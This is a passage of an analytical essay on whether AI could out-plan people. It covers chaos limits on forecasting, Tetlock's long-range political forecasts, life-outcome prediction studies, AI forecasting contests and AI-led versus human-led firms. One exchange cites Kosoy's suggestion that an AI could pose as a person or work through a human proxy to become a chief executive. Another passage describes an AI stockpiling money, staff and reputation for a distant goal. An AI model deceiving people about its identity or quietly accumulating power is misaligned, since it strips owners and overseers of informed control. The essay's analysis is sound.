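Barak and Edelman use the weather to support a general claim about planning (their Claim 1) that the returns to information-processing skill diminish as the horizon grows. They draw a curve in which the error of the best possible forecast rises with the horizon until it levels off at the error of a simple rule, such as predicting the long-run average. Up to that point, forecasting also takes more and more ability. Beyond it, even a very sophisticated forecaster can do no better than the rule.

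The curve is described as a cartoon and has no units, but the formula for error growth can supply some. Suppose errors double every two days. An ordinary forecaster's initial error is 1% of the simple rule's error, and a better forecaster's is a thousand times smaller than the ordinary forecaster's.

| Days ahead | Ordinary forecaster's error | Better forecaster's error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% of the simple rule's | 0.002% |
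| 10 | 32% | 0.03% |
| 20 | No better than the rule | 1% |
| 30 | No better than the rule | 33% |
| 40 | No better than the rule | No better than the rule |

The better forecaster's advantage grows with the horizon and then shrinks. At two days it hardly matters, because both forecasts are excellent. It is largest around day 20, when she can still predict what will happen and the ordinary forecaster can't. By day 40 it has disappeared. Barak and Edelman also say that AI will have a "sweet spot" at horizons that are not too long.

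Their claim is therefore right about the very long run but less useful than it sounds for deciding whether an AI could plan further ahead than people. An AI that can forecast 33 days ahead when people can forecast only 13 has a large advantage in planning, even though neither can forecast day 40. The possible advantage depends on the gap between the human horizon and the predictability limit. For daily weather, the estimates suggest a gap of roughly five days to two weeks. For human affairs, which Barak and Edelman call "chaotic" only in an informal sense, nobody can calculate the limit from known rules, so researchers have to look at how accurate forecasts turn out to be.

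### Growth that doesn't settle down

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of AI alignment, objected that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. In many chaotic systems with a limited range of states, forecasts eventually settle into a fixed distribution. For example, a January forecast for a particular day in July only describes July's climate. But wealth and technology have kept growing for a very long time and are still far from any physical limit. Kosoy argued that this leaves ample room for an AI to plan further ahead than people.

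An economy doesn't return to a long-run average as the weather does. Its growth can make the future easier to predict without giving a better reasoner much advantage. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year on average, with independent random variations of about two percentage points. After 25 years it will be about 64% larger, and the typical error in that forecast is only about 10%. The forecast requires only simple arithmetic, and no AI could do much better if the yearly variations were truly random.

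Barak gave a similar answer, dividing the future into a predictable part and a chaotic part. He argued that the predictable part may keep growing but is best captured by simple rules, and that the chaotic part is noise in the long run. He added that complicated rules tend to be more sensitive to noise, citing theorems about functions of yes-or-no inputs.

Suppose a planner has 101 yes-or-no indicators, each equally likely to be a yes, and has a 1% chance of misreading each one. If the outcome depends on whether most are yes, she will predict it correctly about 95% of the time. If it depends on whether the number of yeses is odd or even, she will be right only about 56% of the time, because a single misread indicator reverses the answer. It therefore makes sense to rely on broad tendencies when information is poor.

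Kosoy considered this suspect unless Barak could make it more rigorous. The theorems don't show that the important questions about the future depend on broad tendencies. An AI that misread fewer indicators would also lose less by using a complicated rule. Extrapolating simple trends also fails when a planner most needs a warning, as it did when Sweden planted oaks for its navy. A planner who could tell which trends were about to end would have a large advantage, though neither Kosoy nor Barak showed that an AI could do this.

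Kosoy's second reply was that the world contains processes on many timescales. Fast processes settle into a temporary balance, which influences the slower ones. A planner can start with the slowest process and work backwards to what needs to happen sooner. The drug company's directors could start with the ageing of the population, which takes decades, then decide what kind of factory to have in ten years and whom to hire this spring.

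Weather forecasting partly supports her view. Forecasters can predict El Niño months ahead without knowing where it will rain next week, and Dong and Mengaldo's model did well by ignoring fast changes. But her approach works only if the details of the fast processes average out. Lorenz argued that small, fast movements can disrupt large, slow ones. A laboratory accident that leads to a new drug can have the same effect. AI has only slightly outdone ECMWF at five to six weeks, so weather forecasting doesn't show a large advantage from better reasoning about slow processes either.

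Her point about growth is stronger when applied to what a planner can do. The effects of an action can build up in a growing system, whereas in one that returns to an average they eventually become impossible to trace. After 30 years, a company that grows by 7% a year will be about 76% larger than it would have been at 5%. Its directors can expect faster growth to leave them better off without knowing what the world will look like by then.

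### Steering without seeing far ahead

Heninger argues that someone who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. But he also describes how professional pinball players succeed by catching the ball with the flippers, aiming it at a ramp that scores many points and returns the ball to them, and keeping it away from the disks. They avoid the chaotic part of the table, so the 12-bounce limit on prediction hardly affects their scores.

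On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* objected that its calculation doesn't establish the limits of playing skill. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the same argument would seem to prove that people can't plan either. Both objections are right that a limit on prediction isn't automatically a limit on success. But they don't show that an AI would steer much better than people. That depends on how much control it has and how quickly it learns that something has gone wrong.

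Frequent correction can replace a long forecast. If a planner brings the error back to e₀ after every interval τ, the error never exceeds e₀ × exp(λτ), however long the plan lasts. If errors double every two days, a correction every two days keeps them from exceeding 2e₀. A pinball player who could nudge the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre of its intended path after every bounce would never be off by more than about half a millimetre, and could keep the ball between the disks indefinitely. People balance a broom on one hand in the same way, without predicting where it will be in a minute.

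A planner can also rely less on forecasts by choosing something that works in many futures. Suppose four futures are equally likely. A specialised laboratory would earn $100 million in one of them and nothing in the others, while a flexible laboratory would earn $40 million in all four. The specialised one would earn only $25 million on average, so a company should build it only if it can forecast the right future more than 40% of the time.

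Money, skilled staff and a good reputation are useful in most futures too, so a planner can collect them before knowing how it will use them. This is probably the simplest way for an AI to pursue a very distant goal. It would need good judgement about what to acquire this year and when to use it, but not a detailed picture of the next century. Other planners would be collecting the same things, which limits how much any one of them can gain this way.

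Chaos can even make steering easier, because a small push can have a large effect. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) explained how to hold a chaotic system in a regular pattern with small, well-timed adjustments. A chaotic system keeps passing close to regular patterns that it can't maintain on its own. The controller waits until the system approaches the chosen pattern, then nudges it so that it lands closer at the next step.

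A simple version uses fish in a pond. Let x be the population as a share of the most the pond could hold, and suppose that next year's population is 3.9 × x × (1 − x). The population varies chaotically from year to year, but if it ever landed exactly on its balance point of 0.7436, it would stay there. If it is 0.7536 one year, it will be 0.7242 the next, almost twice as far from the balance point and on the other side. The manager can raise the multiplier from 3.9 to 4.0 for that one year by feeding the fish a little more. The population then comes to 0.7428 instead, less than a thousandth from the balance point, and the next correction can be less than a tenth as large. The manager can keep the population near the balance point this way without ever predicting more than a year ahead.

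NASA used the same sensitivity to send a spacecraft to a comet in 1985, with several passes by the Moon and very little fuel. Its engineers knew the laws of gravity almost perfectly and could track the spacecraft along the way. The pond's manager also needs a good model of how the fish respond and an accurate count each year. If a harsh winter moved the population further than she could correct, she would have to wait until it came back within the range she could correct. Nobody has steered the weather like this, because nobody can measure it well enough or predict precisely what a nudge would do.

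The drug company's directors can steer many parts of a ten-year programme. If errors in running it doubled every six months, they would grow fourfold between yearly reviews but only by about 12% between monthly ones. An AI that read every laboratory report on the day it arrived could keep them smaller still. It couldn't do the same for errors in the choice of disease, because nobody can check that choice from monthly reports.

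## How far ahead can human affairs be forecast, and does more skill help?

The directors' choice of disease depends on forecasts about rivals, regulators and patients. To find out how far ahead anyone can predict such things, researchers have to collect forecasts and wait to see who was right.

### How to score a forecast

If a forecaster gives a coup a 70% chance and no coup happens, she isn't simply wrong. Most researchers therefore use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast f and the outcome x, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

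(f − x)²

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance. She scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect to score 0.21 if she says so, but 0.30 if she says the event is certain.

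A low score shows skill only if it is lower than a simple rule would get. For example, if one country in ten on a list changes its borders, someone who answers 0% for every country scores 0.10 without knowing anything about them.

### From one year to five

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political forecasts in the 1980s and published the main results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Specialists struggled to forecast better than well-informed people from other fields. They also had trouble beating a simple extrapolation from past frequencies when forecasting changes of leader, policy and the economy. Forecasters can predict political events reasonably well up to about a year ahead, but their accuracy falls towards chance at three to five years, according to a later book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner that Sotala cites.

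Tetlock and colleagues reject the common conclusion that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. They also point out that the original study couldn't show that forecasting beyond five years was futile, because it had no data on the question.

Tetlock's next study, the Good Judgment Project, gave more encouraging results. Its best participants, whom he called superforecasters, scored 0.125 in the first year, compared with 0.185 for the others. (The project's published figures are double these because it used a scale twice as large.) Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' forecasts 100 days ahead. They had no special knowledge of most of the subjects, and some spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts. A newspaper columnist wrote that they had also done about 30% better than intelligence analysts with access to secret data, but Sotala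 warns that this claim comes from one unnamed participant.

The superforecasters were good at breaking questions down. One of them, Bill Flack, had to forecast whether investigators would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, which would suggest poisoning. Flack first looked up whether polonium could survive in a body for years. He then listed the ways it could have got there, including poisoning by Israel, poisoning by a Palestinian rival, and contamination of the body after death to frame Israel, and considered what each would have required. Superforecasters also distinguished between chances of 3% and 4%, and their accuracy fell when researchers rounded their answers to the nearest 5%.

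Both sides of the debate about AI planning can cite Tetlock's results. If well-informed people do little better than chance at five years, the second half of the drug company's ten-year programme is largely guesswork, and a cleverer planner might be guessing too. But the superforecasters, who had ordinary human brains, could forecast about three times as far ahead as other participants, so most people must be well short of the limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast.

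How much skill helps depends on whether it adds a fixed amount of time to a forecaster's horizon or multiplies it. Suppose ordinary forecasters do no better than chance after four years. Superforecasters would have a horizon of about four and a half years if skill adds 200 days, but twelve years if it triples the horizon. In a chaotic system such as the weather, better information adds a fixed amount of time. Whether politics works the same way is unknown, and a comparison between 100 and 300 days is consistent with both possibilities.

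### What experts foresaw over 25 years

There is little evidence about longer forecasts. One reason, according to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, is that people often state their predictions too vaguely for anyone to judge later. Open Philanthropy also commissioned a study of old long-range forecasts, but found its results difficult to learn from.

Tetlock had a few precise long-range forecasts. In 1988 he asked 13 people, and in 1997 another 34, how likely various countries were to declare within 5, 10 and 25 years that they had nuclear weapons. The second group also judged 40 possible border changes, including secessions. Few researchers expected anyone to show skill 25 years ahead, so the exercise was a sideline, and participants spent about a minute on each country.

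By 2022, the last of the 25-year forecasts had reached its end date. India, Pakistan and North Korea had declared themselves nuclear powers, and nine of the 40 borders had changed.

| Brier score | Always answer "no change" | Use the actual rate of change | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
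| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The second rule in the table is hard to beat because it uses the rate at which changes actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance. The nuclear experts still beat it at 25 years, with half its score. On average, they had given a 72% chance to the events that happened and a 9% chance to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. On borders, specialists did no better than non-specialists, and both groups only narrowly beat the rule at 25 years.

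*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock and colleagues, reports how often forecasts were higher for changes that happened than for changes that didn't. Guessing would score 50%. Nuclear experts' scores fell only from 98% on 5-year forecasts to 97% on 25-year forecasts, while non-experts' scores fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, both groups fell from about 86% to 75%.

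The same method therefore gives very different forecast horizons for two questions about world politics. The experts' horizon was longer than 25 years for nuclear weapons, but forecasters predicting borders had lost most of their advantage over the simple rule by then.

The nuclear result is weaker than it looks in the table. All the successes involve three countries, and only 15 of the participants were nuclear experts. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, so the result provides little evidence about subjects that change quickly.

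A different history would also have changed how well the experts scored against non-experts. The experts gave Iran an average 52% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, which it didn't do. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if it had, the experts' advantage grew slightly. When they also counted Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya as declared nuclear powers, the advantage shrank but didn't disappear. A nuclear war would have hurt the experts' scores more. In 1997 they put the chance of one within ten years at 5%, compared with 13% for non-experts. They scored better on this question because no war came, and would have scored worse if one had.

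### Why expertise helped with bombs but not with borders

The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that the difference lies in how regular the causes are. Expertise helps when events follow a pattern that isn't obvious, because anyone can predict an obvious pattern and nobody can predict events that follow none. A country needs particular materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and specialists know what these are. Borders change for many unrelated reasons, and few people are experts on the politics of Sudan, Serbia and Ethiopia at once.

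Treisman also pointed out that the effect of economic development on whether a country becomes democratic is easier to forecast over the long run than over the next few years. Similarly, the company's directors may be able to use ageing to forecast demand over ten years better than next year's sales.

Tetlock and colleagues think a handful of questions might be enough to reproduce the nuclear experts' forecasts: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, whether allies could reassure it, and whether pressure or aid could make it stop. They say expertise is "less about computational crunching power than about framing incisive questions". If they are right, an AI could match the experts with little computation by using the same questions, but it would need better questions to forecast further ahead than they did.

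Some human mistakes would be easy for an AI to avoid. If an event has a constant chance f of happening in each period, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

so a 10% chance over five years becomes 41% over 25. Most forecasters raised their estimates by less than this formula implies. A spreadsheet could correct them, although the formula assumes the risk stays the same, which is often the hard part of the question.

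Averaging many people's forecasts also improved accuracy, most of all for forecasts 25 years ahead, where the differences between forecasters seem to have been mostly random error. Averaging a thousand copies of one AI would probably help much less, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

Even an accurate forecast may not tell a planner what to do. In *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, Paul Poast credits Tetlock and colleagues with testing forecasts systematically instead of picking out famous successes and failures. His main challenge, as they describe it, is that a government that knows Iran has a 30% chance of going nuclear would rather know how much sanctions or an ultimatum would change that chance. The directors likewise need to know what would happen for each disease they might choose.

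A probability alone can still be useful when the planner only has to prepare for an event. A government that had acted whenever the experts' five-year forecast reached 30% would have acted on 82% of the new nuclear powers, with false alarms in 4% of the other cases. A drug company could use such a forecast to decide when to build a second factory, even if it could not affect the event.

### Predicting a child's life

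Political forecasters have few cases to learn from, while researchers who study families have thousands. The Fragile Families Challenge tested how much the extra cases help. Salganik and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*, used a long-running American study of more than 4,000 families, which had collected almost 13,000 variables about them between each child's birth and age nine. The challenge was to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

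The organisers gave competing teams the outcomes for half the families and kept the rest for testing. Valid predictions came from 160 teams, many of them using machine learning. The best predictions explained about 20% of the variation between families in grades and material hardship, and about 5% for the other outcomes. Explaining 20% of the variation makes the typical error only 11% smaller than predicting the average for every family, and explaining 5% makes it less than 3% smaller.

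The organisers' simple model did almost as well. It used only four variables, three about the mother and one about the child or family at age nine. The teams' predictions were also much closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. Different methods mostly failed on the same families, whereas we would expect them to fail on different ones if the methods were the main problem. This suggests that the data lacked the information needed to predict those families' outcomes, or that there was too little data to learn how to use it.

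Savcisens and colleagues (2023) had far more data, from Danish government records that cover about six million people. Their model, life2vec, treats a life as a sequence of dated events, such as a diagnosis, a new job or a move, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. The researchers used records up to the end of 2015 to predict who would die in the next four years. In a test on people aged 35 to 65, half of whom had died, the model was right about 78% of the time. It did better than life tables and several other kinds of model.

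At 78% accuracy, most of the deaths the model predicted would not happen, because few people of these ages die within four years. Suppose two in a hundred do, and the model is right 78% of the time both for those who die and for those who survive. It would predict death for about 23 people in every hundred, and only about one in fifteen of them would die. An insurer could still use these predictions, because it needs to be right on average, but any one person would learn very little from them.

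Life2vec also doesn't show that larger records would have solved the Fragile Families Challenge. Serious illness often appears in medical records years before someone dies, but an eviction may follow from a lost job or a quarrel that hasn't yet happened when the researchers collect their data.

### Missing data or real unpredictability?

When a prediction fails, the cause may have been observable when the prediction was made, or it may have arisen later. Better data collection can help AI only in the first case.

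One test is to add the same kinds of records for more people. If accuracy keeps improving, the model was still learning, and if it levels off, these records contain little more that would improve the forecasts. Researchers can then add new kinds of information, such as bank transactions or teachers' comments. If accuracy jumps, the original records were missing something that people could have known at the time.

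Researchers can also compare how life turns out for people with nearly identical records. If half of a large group of such families are evicted, no method using only those records can predict which ones with better than 50% accuracy. Researchers can then compare earlier forecasts with ones made closer to the event. If predictions made at age 14 are excellent and those made at age nine are poor, the decisive events probably happened in between.

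None of these tests can prove that an outcome is unpredictable in principle, because there may always be a variable that nobody has thought of. Meteorologists can get closer to such a proof by comparing two runs of an atmospheric model, but nobody has a good enough model of family life to do the same.

Some of the researchers behind the challenge interviewed 40 of the families in depth. Their paper, *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (Lundberg et al., 2024), concludes that many life outcomes will probably remain hard to predict even with large datasets and complex algorithms. Forty interviews can't show how much a much larger dataset would improve predictions, but they make it less likely that missing survey questions explain the whole failure.

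### Could politics become as predictable as the weather?

Sotala argues that the validity of a field, meaning how reliably visible cues predict later outcomes, depends partly on the observer. Weather forecasters once relied mostly on guesswork and intuition because they knew of almost no useful cues. Modern meteorology gave them some, and forecasters can now develop real expertise. A field that seems unpredictable to people today might therefore become predictable to a more capable AI.

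Sotala expects that AI could run much larger simulations than people can hold in mind, using explicit rules that it could check and correct after each mistake. A superforecaster who expected Saudi Arabia not to cut oil production could weigh its cash reserves against its spending needs, but he still wrote that the answer "felt no-ish, 80%". An AI could also notice subtler patterns. Sotala's example is that men who "liked" a Facebook page about being confused after waking from naps were more likely to be heterosexual, which no human expert would have guessed.

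Sotala thinks a moderately larger simulation might bring a large gain, because superforecasters saw much further ahead than others and he suspects they didn't consider vastly more factors. But if so, the number of factors may not be what held the others back. In the Fragile Families Challenge, models given thousands of variables barely beat a model with four, and the nuclear experts seem to have relied on a few good questions. These results suggest that choosing the right variables matters more than having many of them. An AI might also become very good at choosing variables, but not because it had a larger memory.

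Subtle patterns are also easier to find when there are many cases. Facebook has millions of users, and Denmark has records of millions of lives, but only three countries became declared nuclear powers between 1988 and 2022. An AI that searched those three cases for subtle patterns would find many, but almost all of them would be coincidences.

Meteorologists also had daily feedback and unchanging laws of physics, and political forecasters usually have neither. People react to forecasts, which the weather doesn't. If an analyst publishes a convincing forecast that treating a disease will be profitable in ten years, companies will start working on treatments, and treating it will become less profitable.

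Sotala's argument is therefore strongest for questions about large numbers of similar people, such as how many patients will stop taking a drug, and much weaker for rare events that depend on a few people's decisions. He accepts that even superforecasters have shown no ability to foresee events like the attacks of 11 September 2001, but he cites Tetlock and Gardner's argument that the consequences of such an event can be much easier to predict once it has happened. After the attacks, for example, one could forecast fairly well whether the United States would threaten military action against the Taliban. Such forecasts would help a planner who can still change course, and an AI might have an advantage simply because it could make them within minutes.

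### How good are AI forecasters?

AI systems were poor forecasters until recently. In a tournament between July and October 2023, GPT-4 was significantly less accurate than the median of the human crowd, and no better than a forecast of 50% on every question.

AI forecasters have improved quickly. The forecasting website Metaculus holds a Cup every season, in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In summer 2025, a system from the start-up Mantic came eighth. In a later Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI from the company Preseen came third behind two people, and a few top superforecasters said they were no longer confident that they could beat the bots. In September 2026, an AI reportedly won a seasonal Cup for the first time.

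Placing high in the Cup is easier than the number of contestants suggests, because most are amateurs and many answer only a few questions. The Cup also rewards early forecasts, which are easier for a bot because it is always available. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the company's own best-placed bot came 33rd of 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Cup. It also came 33rd among the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, so everyone who beat it was in that group.

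Luck also has a large effect on scores over fifty questions. Suppose fifty events each have a 50% chance of happening. One forecaster knows this and always answers 50%, while another answers 40% or 60% at random. The second forecaster will still get the better Brier score about 24% of the time. With 500 questions, this would happen only about 1% of the time.

Metaculus also compares a team of bots with a team of professional forecasters it selects, and as of May 2026 the professionals had won every comparison. One Cup is too short to outweigh that record, but bots can now compete with strong human forecasters, which they could not do in 2023.

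All these contests are short. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a main bot tournament that repeats every four months and a smaller one that runs every two weeks. Metaculus reports that 173 bots in the spring tournament answered 297 questions that opened from 7 January and resolved by the end of May, so every forecast looked less than five months ahead. Metaculus also ranks AI models on most of its open questions, but a ten-year question can't affect the ranking until it resolves.

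In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best language models on ForecastBench, its forecasting test, but that the models would catch up in about a year if the trend continued. Some of the test's questions look three, five or ten years ahead. But the test began in July 2024, so the first three-year forecasts can't be checked until July 2027, when the models that made them will be long out of date.

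Therefore, nobody has measured how well an AI forecasts human affairs several years ahead. The drug company could reasonably ask an AI whether a regulator will approve a rival's drug by the spring, but it would have no track record for judging the AI's answer about which disease to work on for the next decade.

Before the long forecasts can be checked, researchers could still get a clue by comparing a strong model with a weak one over several shorter periods. Suppose the strong model is as accurate 30 days ahead as the weak one is at ten. If skill multiplies the horizon, the strong model should be as accurate at 300 days as the weak one is at 100. If skill only adds a fixed amount of time, the strong model should be as accurate at 300 days as the weak one is at 280. In that case, an AI that beat every superforecaster over a few months might have almost no advantage over ten years.

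## Would an AI planner outdo people who use AI tools?

An AI that saw only slightly further ahead than its rivals might still beat them, but the rivals would have AI too. Barak and Edelman therefore ask which of two imagined firms would do better, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, or one consisting entirely of AI.

Their comparison depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term AI. Short-term AI produces work that people can judge on delivery, such as a program or a bridge design. Long-term AI pursues a strategy over years, and people can't judge that strategy with confidence until it has been carried out. Both firms can use short-term AI, so the all-AI firm's advantage would have to come from better strategy. Barak and Edelman expect that advantage to be small, if it exists.

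A reader of Barak's blog objected that scientists and engineers also plan for the long term. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a possible proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman turned the outline into a proof. The objection is fair, but it mostly changes which work counts as short-term and which as long-term. At the drug company, a chemist's daily experiments would be short-term work, and her choice of research programme would be long-term. Both firms could leave the experiments to AI, but they would differ in who chose the programme.

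### An adviser or a chief executive

Barak and Edelman describe two ways to use AI for strategy. One is as an adviser that simulates the effects of decisions and makes suggestions, while people decide. The adviser has to explain how each suggestion would improve something people can measure. For example, it might advise selling a product at a loss to gain market share.

An AI chief executive would choose a whole strategy, which might not improve any such measure along the way or have a short explanation. The company would benefit only if it followed the strategy to the end, so its owners would have to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible boards would do this, since people disagree even about human chief executives. They cite Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, whose success is disputed even in hindsight.

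Suppose an AI chief executive told the drug company's directors to close their most profitable laboratory and buy a chain of pharmacies. If it could explain that pharmacy records would reveal which drugs patients stop taking, the directors could weigh the idea. A human-led rival could get the same idea from its AI adviser. The AI chief executive therefore has an advantage only with plans that work but it can't explain well enough to convince a board.

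Barak and Edelman suggest that there may be few of these, because checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. Quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, but undergraduates now learn it with brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks. However, physicists can test quantum mechanics in a laboratory. A strategy depends on forecasts about rivals and patients, so the directors might understand the AI's explanation and still not know whether to believe it.

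Barak and Edelman see no evidence in what AI has achieved so far that an AI chief executive would have superhuman intuition it couldn't put into words, though they can't rule it out. They add that a great executive's gut feelings are often about which measure matters most, such as market share or short-term profit. A person could choose the measure and leave the AI to work out how to improve it.

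Boards trust people without full explanations if those people have succeeded before. A chess engine can earn the same trust by winning thousands of games, but an AI that made ten-year plans would need decades to do so. Barak replied to Kosoy that people would want an AI leader to be far better than a human one. Kosoy answered that the AI could pose as a person or work through one, since plenty of people would volunteer if it made them rich. This might get the AI into the job, but it wouldn't improve its plans.

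### Could people borrow the planner's judgement?

Barak and Edelman think that if someone did build a successful long-term AI, people might be able to extract its most useful parts and use them as short-term tools. They again point to chess, where AlphaZero learned to win whole games by reinforcement learning. Some of its components inspired improvements to Stockfish, an engine that doesn't use reinforcement learning and relies partly on features people designed. When they wrote in 2022, the latest Stockfish could beat engines trained the way AlphaZero was.

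One critic replied that Stockfish doesn't look like a successful case of extraction, and that it isn't clear how anyone could extract a working part of an AI without its goal, even in principle. Stockfish's developers borrowed ideas from AlphaZero rather than removing a part of it.

The most valuable part of an AI planner may also be the hardest to turn into a short-term tool. A chess engine's score for a position is useful because it reflects how the game is likely to end. A similar part taken from an AI chief executive would score the drug company's current situation, and that score would be a long-range forecast. The human-led firm could use the forecast without giving up control. But it would have to trust the score, and testing it would take about as long as testing the AI chief executive.

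Barak was still recommending the essay some months later, in the version of his May 2023 post *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* that appears on his blog, Windows on Theory.

### Are the best leaders the cleverest people?

If better reasoning made people much better at long-range strategy, we might expect the cleverest people to be in charge. Barak and Edelman check this against Swedish data. Almost all Swedish men used to take an ability test at about 18, before military service, and the army scored it from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5.

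| Occupation | Average score | Average yearly earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568,000 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640,000 |

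The heads of large companies earned three times as much as doctors but had scored lower. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population.

The army's test could not have shown this, because everyone in the top 4% gets the same score, a 9. But most leaders scored lower. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, studied 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom ran companies between 2004 and 2010. Only 17% of those who ran the largest companies had scored a 9.

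Their results nonetheless show a smaller gap in intelligence between doctors and the heads of large companies than the table does. They counted a company as large if it had assets of more than 10 billion kronor, a much higher bar than 250 employees. The 148 men who ran such companies averaged 7.16, compared with 7.49 for doctors, which is about half the gap in the table. The average also rose steadily with company size.

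These executives stood out more in their army interviews, in which psychologists rated recruits on qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The heads of the largest companies averaged 7.36 on the interview score, a full point above doctors. The median executive in this group was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, but in the top 5% for cognitive ability, interview score and height combined.

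We should expect this pattern if boards look for several qualities at once. Suppose ten unrelated qualities contribute equally to leadership, and boards choose people three standard deviations above average overall, roughly the top 0.1%. Those people would average only 3/√10, or about 0.95, standard deviations above the mean on each quality. The heads of large companies in the table are about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean on cognitive ability, so their scores are consistent with it being one of ten equally important qualities.

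An AI might have far more cognitive ability than any executive, so it matters whether extra ability keeps helping. Adams and colleagues found that chief executives' pay rose almost in a straight line with cognitive ability, even within the top 4%. In the long-running American study of precocious young people that Sotala cites, ability predicted patents and doctorates even within the top 1%. Neither result suggests that more ability stops helping people above some level.

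But the three traits together accounted for only about 9% of the differences in chief executives' pay, and much of that was because men with higher scores ran larger companies. More than 60,000 Swedish men had a better combination of these traits than the median chief executive of the largest companies. Adams and colleagues suggest that work experience, connections and luck may explain who gets the top jobs.

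### How much do executives matter?

Barak and Edelman also doubt that leadership talent carries over between settings the way talent for chess or mathematics does. Their example is Steve Jobs, who was far more successful at Apple than at NeXT, the computer company he founded between his two periods at Apple. Kosoy replied that a brilliant mathematician may likewise prove one theorem and fail to prove the next.

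To settle this, researchers need to compare companies' results under different leaders, but luck alone can make leaders look different. Suppose all executives were equally good and each ran a company for four years, with results that varied at random. Differences between their four-year averages would still account for about a quarter of the variation in yearly results.

Adams and colleagues tested whether executives' results differ by more than chance. They followed about 1,700 executives who had run at least two companies, and allowed for lasting differences between the companies. The executives' profitability varied almost five times as much as we would expect from luck if each year's results were independent, so some executives seem to perform consistently well or badly across companies.

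The true effect is probably smaller, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Boards also choose when to replace an executive, and a company that has just had a terrible year is likely to recover somewhat whoever takes over. Studies of events that boards don't choose avoid this second problem. Adams and colleagues cite one, of companies whose chief executives were in hospital, as evidence that chief executives matter.

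Cognitive ability explained almost none of the differences between executives. Companies whose executives scored higher had slightly lower profits, perhaps because companies in trouble look for better leaders. This counts against the idea that a somewhat cleverer planner would easily beat a human executive. It is weaker evidence about an AI with abilities far outside the human range, because no executive in the Swedish data had such abilities.

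### Winning by a little, many times

Several critics of the essay pointed out that a planner can beat its rivals by being only slightly better. One argued that forecasting the weather one day further ahead could greatly affect military strategy. In June 1944, for example, Allied forecasters predicted a brief improvement in the weather over the English Channel that German forecasters missed, which helped the D-Day landings surprise the defenders. Better reasoning alone doesn't explain the Allies' forecast, because they also had more weather reports from the Atlantic.

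Small advantages also add up. Suppose the all-AI firm wins 52% of its contests with the human-led firm, and the results are independent.

| Number of contests | Chance that the all-AI firm wins more than half |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 100 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 89% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% |

The all-AI firm's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of contests, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. Over 100 contests, the firm can expect to win four more than its rival, but luck typically shifts this lead by about ten. Over 1,000 contests, the expected lead is 40, and luck typically shifts it by about 32. With half the advantage, the firm would need four times as many contests to be equally likely to finish ahead.

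An AI would therefore benefit most in contests that come up often, such as setting prices or bidding for customers. But people can quickly judge the result of each one, so short-term AI should also do well at them, and the human-led firm would have that too. Choosing which disease to work on for the next ten years comes up much less often. If the two firms competed over three such choices in a row, which would take thirty years, the all-AI firm would come out ahead only 53% of the time.

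Real contests are often not independent, because a recession or a new law can decide many of them at once. If any two results have a correlation of 0.1, the all-AI firm's chance of winning most of a thousand contests falls from 89% to about 55%. The human-led firm can also learn from its rival. If the AI wins because of a new pricing method, the human-led firm can copy it, and the advantage may disappear after fifty contests.

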